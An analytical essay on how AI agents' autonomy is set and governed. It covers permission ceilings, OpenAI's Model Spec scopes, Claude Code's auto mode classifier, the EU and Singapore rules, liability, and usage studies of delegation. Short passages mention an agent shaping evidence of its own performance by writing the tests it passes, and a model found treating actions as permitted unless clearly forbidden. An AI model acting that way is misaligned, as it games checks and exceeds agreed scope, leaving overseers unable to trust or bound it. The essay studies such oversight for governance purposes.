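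Permission also has to depend on where the system will work. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots (distinct from Liu and colleagues' framework with the same initials), gives the example of a robot that can work autonomously in a warehouse. That ability does not authorise it to work with the same autonomy in a care home, where the people around it are more vulnerable.

If good performance were enough for promotion, these schemes would make autonomy rise with capability as a matter of policy. Requiring a person's authorisation prevents this only if that person sometimes refuses. Zhang and Zhang want a firmer limit. They would let performance affect what an agent may do only beneath "a bound that no performance can move". In their notation, the agent's active permissions at time *t* are

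P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B

Here P_proposed(t) is the set of permissions proposed at time t, B is the ceiling the user set when granting authority, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that are in both sets. Suppose the ceiling covers editing and testing one software project. After good results, the agent might be able to edit more of the project's files without asking, but it could not release the software unless the user issued a new grant.

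A fixed ceiling is especially important when an agent can influence the evidence about its own performance, for example by writing the tests it then passes. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot exceed the ceilings its users have set if a monitor outside its control checks every consequential action and correctly judges what each action could do. The proof does not establish how high the ceiling should be, and a user who is impressed by a new model can always set a higher one.

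## Who sets an agent's autonomy

Most users who limit an agent's autonomy choose from options that other people left open. Suppose an accountancy firm deploys an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The developer trained the model to confirm before sending messages, unless its instructions allow otherwise. The firm tells the agent to send routine reminders without asking, and a trigger starts it whenever an invoice is 30 days overdue. One accountant wants to see every letter to her largest client before it goes out, so she turns on approval for that account. The agent then finds an email from another client disputing a bill, so it stops to ask whether to send the reminder.

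In this example, the firm gave the agent more autonomy than the developer's training would have, the accountant reduced it for one client, and the model paused in a situation nobody had planned for.

| Layer | What it controls | How it can widen autonomy | How it can narrow autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, product features and default settings | Train the model to ask less, or ship a default without approvals | Remove a mode, or make some actions always need approval |
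| Deployer | Instructions, triggers, tools and permissions in one organisation | Start the agent automatically, with nobody present | Lock settings that staff could otherwise change |
| User | The request, the mode and any standing approvals | Allow a whole class of commands in advance | Ask to see a plan first, or interrupt |
| Model | When to pause within those settings | Go ahead on an unclear point, or exceed its limits | Ask a question, or decline to act |

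One party often occupies several layers. A freelance programmer who subscribes to Claude Code is both deployer and user, and OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. The developer also partly occupies the model's layer, because training produces the model's tendency to pause, though the developer can't foresee each pause.

When software enforces limits set at several levels, the strictest one applies. If an administrator disables full auto-approval, no employee can switch it on. A default is much weaker, since it affects only people who do not change it. Standing approvals can outlast the reason for them. A programmer who allows all Python commands in May, to avoid approving the same test fifty times, may have forgotten the rule by August, when the agent writes a script that deletes old records and can run it without further approval.

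### The agreed scope in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including when they should act alone. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by rules that OpenAI can vary between products, instructions from "developers", instructions from users, and defaults that context alone can override. A "developer" is a customer that builds something on OpenAI's models, so it is usually the deployer in the terms used here. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the chain of command also covers vague instructions, where the model has to fill in details itself while controlling side effects.

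One fixed rule is that a model may act alone only within "a clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects, such as spending money or using personal data, are acceptable, and when it must pause. Every scope has a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it passes work to must keep to the same scope. The model may not go outside the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider one.

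Product settings can establish the scope of an agent's autonomy. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user has switched on an option to apply code changes automatically, so the model fixes a memory leak directly in the user's editor. In another, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The user gives the dates, hotel area and departure airport but no budget or time limit, so OpenAI still recommends that the assistant propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and check with the user before spending any money.

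Businesses and their users cannot remove the requirement that an agent have a scope, but they have considerable freedom over how wide it is. The document classes acquiring resources and creating further agents as high-risk, but permits both with explicit authorisation. OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose customers. Competition is a weaker check on a business that gives its agent too much autonomy, especially if the people harmed are not its customers.

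The bigger limitation is that the document describes intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it. The rule about scope was in place months before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that the model tended to do nearly the opposite, treating an action as allowed unless something clearly prohibited it. OpenAI also recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A platform could then enforce those limits in software, whatever the model had learned to do.

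### Auto mode in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

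Auto mode stayed optional for longer on the Enterprise plan, for customers using Claude's programming interface, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic planned to make it the default for these customers within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that it would extend the change beyond Claude Code the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default in their organisations.

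Users can still switch modes with a keyboard shortcut or a menu. Those who had already chosen another default keep it, although they may see a one-time prompt inviting them to change. Administrators can fix a default for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off entirely. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and a more cautious company could use them to prohibit it.

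Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy than command-by-command approval does, but perhaps less than the settings many people were already using. Anthropic reports how far users had loosened their permissions by June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
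- 62% had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

Many of the rules were also very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, but it did not make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user who allows Python so that the agent can run tests may not realise how much else the rule permits.

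Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, so the developer restricts permissions the user had granted. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation can add its own prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the action.

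The figures suggest that Anthropic was partly following what its users already did, but they are weaker evidence that users freely wanted more autonomy. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again", perhaps for a harmless command. Three quarters of interactive sessions did not start in the bypass mode. Anthropic's earlier default also produced the prompts that users were trying to avoid. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because repeated requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

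People who received prompts for individual actions approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that users exercise more judgement over the direction of the work than over single commands, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. A developer that wants users to make real decisions could therefore ask them fewer questions, and only about the plan.

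Anthropic justifies the new default mainly on safety grounds, including an experiment in which the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. It also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, so it has a commercial interest in the change as well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which requires them to recognise such a change before the agent makes it.

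Anthropic's competitors also offer several degrees of autonomy. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode, both of which appeared in a security evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. At the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Google set very different defaults for different products. Its ordinary Gemini assistant waited for a new message after each set of actions, while agents built on its Gemini Enterprise platform could start when an email arrived and finish without anyone's involvement.

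### Agents that a business designs and leaves running

With enterprise agent builders, the deployer makes most of the choices before the agent starts work. Staufer and colleagues describe how this works in Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot. A customer creates an agent by filling in a prompt template, and decides which tools it can use and whether its actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can work in the background without approval.

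Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that researches new contacts and writes notes about them. The manager refines the instructions, approves each action in a few trial runs, and then sets the agent to start whenever someone adds a contact. A month later, a colleague imports 2,000 contacts from a trade fair and sets off 2,000 runs, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists.

It is hard to say who the user is here. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which could mean the manager, who wrote a standing request, or the colleague, whose import started the runs. Neither is following the work. Since no one will be there to approve the agent's actions, the manager has to prevent problems at the design stage, and can do so only for situations they imagine. For example, if the trade fair list contains people who asked the company not to keep information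 about them, the agent will probably write notes on them too.

Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms in the AI Agent Index have an AI assistant that helps customers design agents, so AI may also influence which triggers and permissions customers choose. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents often run on triggers with no human involvement, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit. The true number is probably higher, because they leave out Breeze although they rate its automatically triggered agents at Level 5.

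Control is split between the companies involved. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see or control what the other contributed. For example, HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use Breeze, and they can't inspect the model. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's system selects the model automatically. The sales manager's agent could therefore start asking for input less often even if the manager changes nothing.

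Customers of builder platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce also have to provide much of the protection themselves, because these platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules, while consumer products usually have them built in. The people with the most freedom to widen an agent's autonomy therefore often start with the fewest restrictions. This is risky for a small business that assumes the platform has dealt with safety.

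### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer", who uses it at work. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as both "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and "capabilities to operate without human intervention" (as quoted by Cihon and colleagues). A deployer can change a system's independence by adding an approval step, but this does not change its capabilities.

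Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers must build the necessary measures into the system where feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it.

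Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider cannot satisfy the Act with a stop button that no customer could use in practice. But neither article sets a maximum level of autonomy or generally requires a person to approve each action. An exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

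The duties also cover only some agents. The main high-risk uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be covered, but one that fixes bugs in a shopping website would not. For most agents in the AI Agent Index, whether the duties apply depends on how the customer uses the agent.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect for the eight areas in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the date to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules has until August 2028. The oversight duties did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen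 Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic, and that they only gave Brussels more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

Businesses that build their own agents may have heavier duties than they expect. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on another company's system, modifies it substantially, or uses it for a high-risk purpose. A company that used a general-purpose agent builder to make a tool that rejects job applicants would be responsible for designing the oversight, despite having no access to the model's internals.

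### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore's government addresses agents more directly, though through guidance. In January, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and new practices, for example on agents supplied by third parties.

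The framework treats autonomy as something the deployer can set through the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. It adapts the scale by Feng and colleagues into four levels of human involvement. The emphasis on instructions is a useful addition because an agent that has to follow a detailed written procedure makes fewer decisions than one that uses its own judgement, even if nobody approves the actions of either. A business could therefore reduce its agent's freedom without adding approval prompts.

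*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, emphasises that humans are "ultimately accountable". IMDA suggests a possible division of work within the deploying organisation, in which senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach, product teams design and test the agents, security teams set minimum protections, and users follow the policies and report problems. The organisation chooses which actions a person must approve, and users may add others, such as purchases above a certain amount.

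IMDA also recommends that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. A clerk who cannot approve payments could not authorise an agent to make them. This rule mainly limits what the agent can access. A clerk authorised to pay bills of up to £1,000 could still let an agent pay two hundred of them overnight, unless the organisation also limited the number or total value of payments.

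The main difficulty is that deployers are accountable for behaviour they only partly control. IMDA advises them to settle responsibilities in their contracts with suppliers and to check that a product has adequate controls and logs. If they can't do this, it advises them to find an alternative or restrict what the agent does. A bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small shop probably has to accept the standard contract, so it can only choose between using the agent less and not using it at all.

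### Liability when the user has little control

Liability law determines who pays after an agent causes harm, so it affects how carefully people choose the agent's autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes that liability should move from users towards developers as autonomy increases. It concentrates on negligence, where an injured person usually has to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A user who had no control over the agent could hardly have prevented the harm by taking more care.

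The proposal is based on British law for self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A 2024 act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Interface's proposal would leave liability largely with the user at Levels 1 and 2 of its five levels of agent autonomy, begin to shift it at Levels 3 and 4, and place more of it on developers and providers at Level 5.

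The analogy is weaker for agents whose users choose their level of autonomy. A passenger cannot turn a driver-assistance system into a robotaxi, but a programmer can switch off Claude Code's approval prompts in seconds. If liability followed control, the programmer would become less liable by giving it up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the law on principals, the people or companies an agent acts for. Their liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control they exercise, so a company might escape liability by failing to control its agent.

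Interface partly anticipates the problem by recommending standards of care for users that cover how they configure an agent. A court could then ask whether switching off the prompts was careless. The legal scholar Noam Kolt's more general solution, summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would base liability on each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. The programmer could have left the prompts on, and the developer could have warned more clearly or blocked the most destructive commands, so both might have to pay. To apply this test, courts would need records of who set the agent's scope and who approved its actions.

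Some existing law holds developers responsible whatever level of autonomy the customer chose. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, counts software as a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that producers are liable for harm from defects without proof of carelessness, even if the defect arose from what the system learned after release. It is less clear whether a risky setting counts as a defect when the customer selected it from a menu. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

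Contract law tends to hold deployers to the agreements their agents make. In Australia, a contract made by an automated system is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each of its actions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. A wholesaler whose unattended agent orders ten times too much stock would therefore need another reason to cancel the purchase.

### Developers, deployers or users

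Developers know best how their models fail. They can test a default on thousands of sessions and correct a mistake for everyone at once, while individual users have no comparable evidence when they pick a mode. Users also approve most individual prompts, which suggests that a safe default may protect them better than another prompt.

But a developer usually does not know what is at stake. Deleting a database is routine in a test environment and could be disastrous in a hospital, and a model may not be able to distinguish the two. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by giving its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, but it can't include details like the failure of a customer's only backup last night. Developers also earn money when agents do more work, which gives them a reason to prefer defaults that interrupt less.

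Deployers are more likely to know about the backup. They understand the setting, they can impose a rule on all their staff, and both the AI Act and Singapore's framework make them answerable for oversight. ExxonMobil uses this knowledge when it keeps a capable system at a lower autonomy level because engineers could not undo a bad decision. But many deployers lack ExxonMobil's resources and bargaining power. A business with eight employees has no team to test an agent and cannot compel a platform to add a missing control. Deployers may also keep the savings from removing human checks while the errors harm their customers.

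The case for letting users decide is that the right level of autonomy can change several times a day, and nobody else can follow these changes so closely. A programmer may want no interruptions while experimenting with a disposable script, then want to approve every command an hour later when working on the payroll. But users often make these choices when they are tired of prompts, and the broad Python rules suggest that some allow more than they realise. They may also risk other people's money or data.

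These cases conflict less if different parties can hold the power to narrow an agent's autonomy and the power to widen it. Letting users add restrictions does little harm beyond taking up their time, but letting them remove restrictions can harm others. It therefore makes sense for the deployer to set an upper limit on autonomy and for the developer to make sure the deployer can enforce it. The limit should not be so low that people stop reading the agent's requests for approval, or look for ways around them as Gusto's engineers did.

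Claude Code comes close to this arrangement in a company with an attentive administrator, who can turn off auto mode or add prohibitions that employees cannot lift. An individual subscriber has no administrator, so the agent's only limits are the subscriber's own and those Anthropic has chosen.

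## Whether users are moving from collaboration to delegation

An individual subscriber to Claude Code can approve each command or let the agent run without asking. Users can collaborate with an agent step by step or delegate the whole task to it, and their choices over time are some of the most direct evidence on whether autonomy rises in practice as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI hold most of the records. Their researchers have measured how long an agent runs before it stops, how often users approve actions in advance, who makes the decisions, and how much work people hand over at once. These measures do not all show the same trend.

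### Longer runs and fewer approvals in Claude Code

In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Ordinary use hardly changed by this measure, since the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

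The length of a turn is only a rough guide to autonomy. A 30-minute turn counts the same whether the user reads every line as it appears or steps away. Faster models and parallel agents also shorten turns, even when the user is no more involved.

Approval rates measure users' decisions more directly. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

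This is plausible, but the experience curve may exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have needed a few weeks to find the setting they wanted. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent that adapts its autonomy to each developer, notes that developers often discover their preferred level of oversight only after working with an agent for a while.

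The interruptions are also weaker evidence of careful supervision than they first appear. Even at a 9% interruption rate, about 91% of turns run without one. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how closely the users were watching.

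Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features such as plan mode may also cause some of the stops.

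### What the smooth growth shows

The longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, the length of these turns should have jumped sharply with each new model. It suggests that experienced users were gradually trusting Claude more and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product itself was improving. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise a "deployment overhang".

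The lack of jumps when new models are released is weak evidence that the models didn't cause the change, because people need time to find out what a new model can do. A team that turns off its approval prompts because a model makes fewer mistakes will probably do so after weeks or months of using it. If thousands of teams respond to the same release at different speeds, the combined change will be gradual, even if the new model caused all of it.

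The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Claude had presumably not become less capable, so something else must have shortened them. This supports the narrow claim that capability alone does not determine how long agents run, but it makes the earlier rise harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that turns may have shortened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

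New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length without anyone changing their habits. Suppose newcomers double the total number of turns, and none of their turns is long. The 99.9th percentile for all users is then the 99.8th percentile for existing users, which is lower. The mix of work could have affected the rise in a similar way. If the return to work shortened the longest turns in January, hobby projects over the holidays may have lengthened them in December.

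The AI newsletter Latent Space observed that the figure in the same chart rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A couple of weeks of data cannot establish that the model caused the rebound, but Anthropic's argument depends on the figure not responding to releases in this way.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are separate evidence for an overhang. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, even as human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and a better model could explain both changes. To show that a given model could handle more autonomy than it had, Anthropic would need to compare that model's results with and without the extra supervision.

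### Who makes the decisions

A user can specify every detail of the work and then leave an agent alone for a long time, so neither the time an agent works alone nor the user's approvals show who is directing the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The decisions covered planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

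On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner who wants a page showing which products are running low might decide that the warning should appear when ten items are left and that suppliers should not see the page, while Claude chooses the files, the programming language and the database query. This division doesn't fit neatly on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an agent that does most of the work also does most of the planning.

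The figures are averages over seven months, so they show how labour was divided but not whether that division changed. The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as scripts that start Claude automatically, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. People probably delegate most fully in those cases.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users who keep more of the decisions therefore tend to check in more often, although the difference is only twofold.

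Expertise made a similar difference. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce could count as an expert.

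Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more (1.09^4 ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures. The expertise rating is also partly circular, because Claude inferred it from the transcript using signs such as how precisely the user framed their directions, and a precise request is easier to carry out without asking for more information.

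Still, experts have good reason to delegate more. Expert sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success about twice as often as novice sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An expert can write a better request and is more likely to notice when the result is wrong. This kind of delegation can grow as users learn more about their field, even if the model doesn't improve.

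### Why chat moved the other way

Conversations in Claude's chat product trended towards collaboration. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into five patterns and groups these as automation or augmentation. In the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), automation includes "directive" requests, such as translating a document, and "feedback loops", such as having Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude, or gets feedback.

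The January 2026 edition reported that augmentation had grown to just over half of chat conversations since the September edition (Anthropic, 2025), while automation still dominated among programs that call Claude directly. The March edition, which used data from a week in February, found another slight rise in augmentation in chat. During part of the same period, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length.

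According to Anthropic, small increases in learning and validation drove the rise in augmentation in the March edition. More casual users had signed up, personal conversations had grown from 35% to 42% of the total since November, and simple questions about topics such as sports results and the weather had become more common. Someone who asks for last night's score is presumably learning something, so the conversation would count as augmentation, but it involves no work to collaborate on. The rise is therefore not evidence that people were taking work back from Claude.

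Meanwhile, coding was moving from chat to Claude Code. This shift probably did not cause the rise in augmentation, because Anthropic describes the coding that left chat as largely augmentative. But it means that chat shows less and less of how programmers use Claude.

The March edition also reports that users gave Claude more autonomy in chat than before, even though augmentation rose. Both can be true because automation in the Economic Index is not the same as autonomy. A person who asks for dinner ideas leaves the choice of dishes to Claude but still does all the cooking, while a feedback loop counts as automation even though it can involve the user at every round.

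Automation fell sharply in the March edition among programs that call Claude directly. The fall is hard to interpret because some of it may come from a change in the sample. Claude Code now accounts for a large share of this traffic, and it splits each job into small calls that Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks.

In chat, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work on a task with Claude over several rounds, and much less likely to hand over responsibility with a single directive. Experienced Claude Code users, by contrast, auto-approve more. These findings are compatible, as a programmer could let every command run and then send five rounds of corrections. The chat result may also come from who the longer-term users are, because early adopters often had technical, high-value uses for Claude, and the sample leaves out anyone who signed up a year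 ago and has since stopped using it.

### Larger tasks and parallel agents in Codex

OpenAI's data show people handing over larger pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, which has spread beyond coding to other kinds of work. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person, using a random 0.1% of the individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

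These shares would rise even if requests stayed the same size, as long as people made more of them. If each request has the same chance p of passing the threshold, a user who makes n independent requests in a month has this chance of making at least one that passes:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

On this simple model, a 2.8-fold increase in requests per user would be enough to raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%, but it would raise the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%, far below the reported 25.6%. So unless the estimates are badly wrong, people did start to hand over larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the thresholds as directional, because an AI model estimated the times.

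A user can open with a large request, which looks like delegation, and then work in a way that looks more like collaboration. In May, the first request in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues infer that users tend to start with the broadest part of the job and then make narrower refinements. For example, someone might ask for a whole booking website and then ask for corrections to its calendar.

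The study also compares OpenAI's staff with two groups of outside users, those on personal plans and those on business plans, in June 2026.

| Measure | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of all text generated in the two products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
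| Codex users who used a "skill" (saved instructions for a kind of task) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Nearly 29% of the staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. On 11 June, the median employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. That is possible only with several agents running in parallel, and one person cannot follow each of them step by step.

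However, staff who choose Codex over ChatGPT are not always delegating. About 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, so some were probably ordinary conversations. Codex's share of the text therefore overstates how much work staff delegate, and the number of parallel agents is better evidence of delegation.

Johnston and colleagues argue that people with the same model would use agents in similar ways if adoption depended only on what the model can do. They attribute the large gaps in use to context. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, share advice, and get company training in Codex. Recruiters and lawyers there went from generating about 20% of their text in Codex in early April to about 75% within a month, during a wider internal push that included training sessions.

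This is better evidence than the smooth growth in Claude Code because it compares people at the same moment. It shows that people can delegate very different amounts at the same level of capability. But it does not show that delegation would have stayed the same if the models had not improved. Between April and June, the heaviest users' daily running time rose in all three groups, by about 88% among staff, 25% on business plans and 50% on personal plans.

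Anthropic's workforce has changed in a similar direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The agents' total first overtook the employees' in March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Because these hours overlap, the ratio does not mean that people have handed over six-sevenths of their work. Employees' limited attention now limits how much the agents can do.

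### Evidence from outside the vendors

Anthropic and OpenAI supply the data for all these usage studies, and their own models do most of the classifying. Everyone who wrote the Codex study worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Evidence that customers trust agents with more work helps to sell agents. The companies do publish results that don't fit that account well, such as the shift in chat, but outsiders cannot read the underlying sessions to check the labels.

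For *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that outsiders can examine. The sessions come from more than 700 public software projects whose developers chose to log their work with agents. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The logs record which lines of the final code the agent wrote and which a person wrote.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept, which the researchers call "vibe coding". In another 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. The longest turns were slightly longer than in Anthropic's study, with a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour.

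This is the clearest independent sign of a move towards delegation, but it measures who wrote the code rather than who directed the work. A developer could specify how every function behaves, reject three versions of each, and still count as a vibe coder. Such close direction seems to be common. In 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions, the user was an "expert nitpicker", who knew what they wanted and corrected the agent's work in detail. Across all sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%.

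Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while Anthropic found that Claude asks more often than people interrupt it. The two studies cover different users and months, and they may count questions differently. If agents rarely ask, users can delegate the coding but still have to catch misunderstandings themselves, after the agent has acted on them.

The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to publish their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most programmers. The dataset is also growing fast, and some of the rise in vibe coding may come from new projects joining, as with the new users of Claude Code.

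Surveys can reach developers who would not publish their logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In a pilot, they asked about autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five roles, but participants found the roles slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey used a plain five-point scale, from close supervision to independent work, for each of 11 activities.

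Developers most often gave agents high autonomy (4 or 5) in testing, at 53%, and least often in planning, at 34%. This fits Anthropic's finding that people keep most of the planning decisions. After handing over work, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. However, 64% of all developers often approved at least one type of action without close review.

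The survey is small and relies on what people say they do. The researchers also discarded nearly two-thirds of the responses, many because people had finished too quickly. The survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's habits changed. The independent studies that observe people directly have not filled this gap. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which examines how developers supervise coding agents, observed sessions of about 40 minutes and recommends following people for longer.

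### Trust, products and a changing mix of work

Delegation has grown among the heaviest users of coding agents. The same people may have come to trust agents more, companies may have built products that make delegation easier, or the mix of tasks and users may have changed. The cause matters for whether autonomy is separable from capability in practice.

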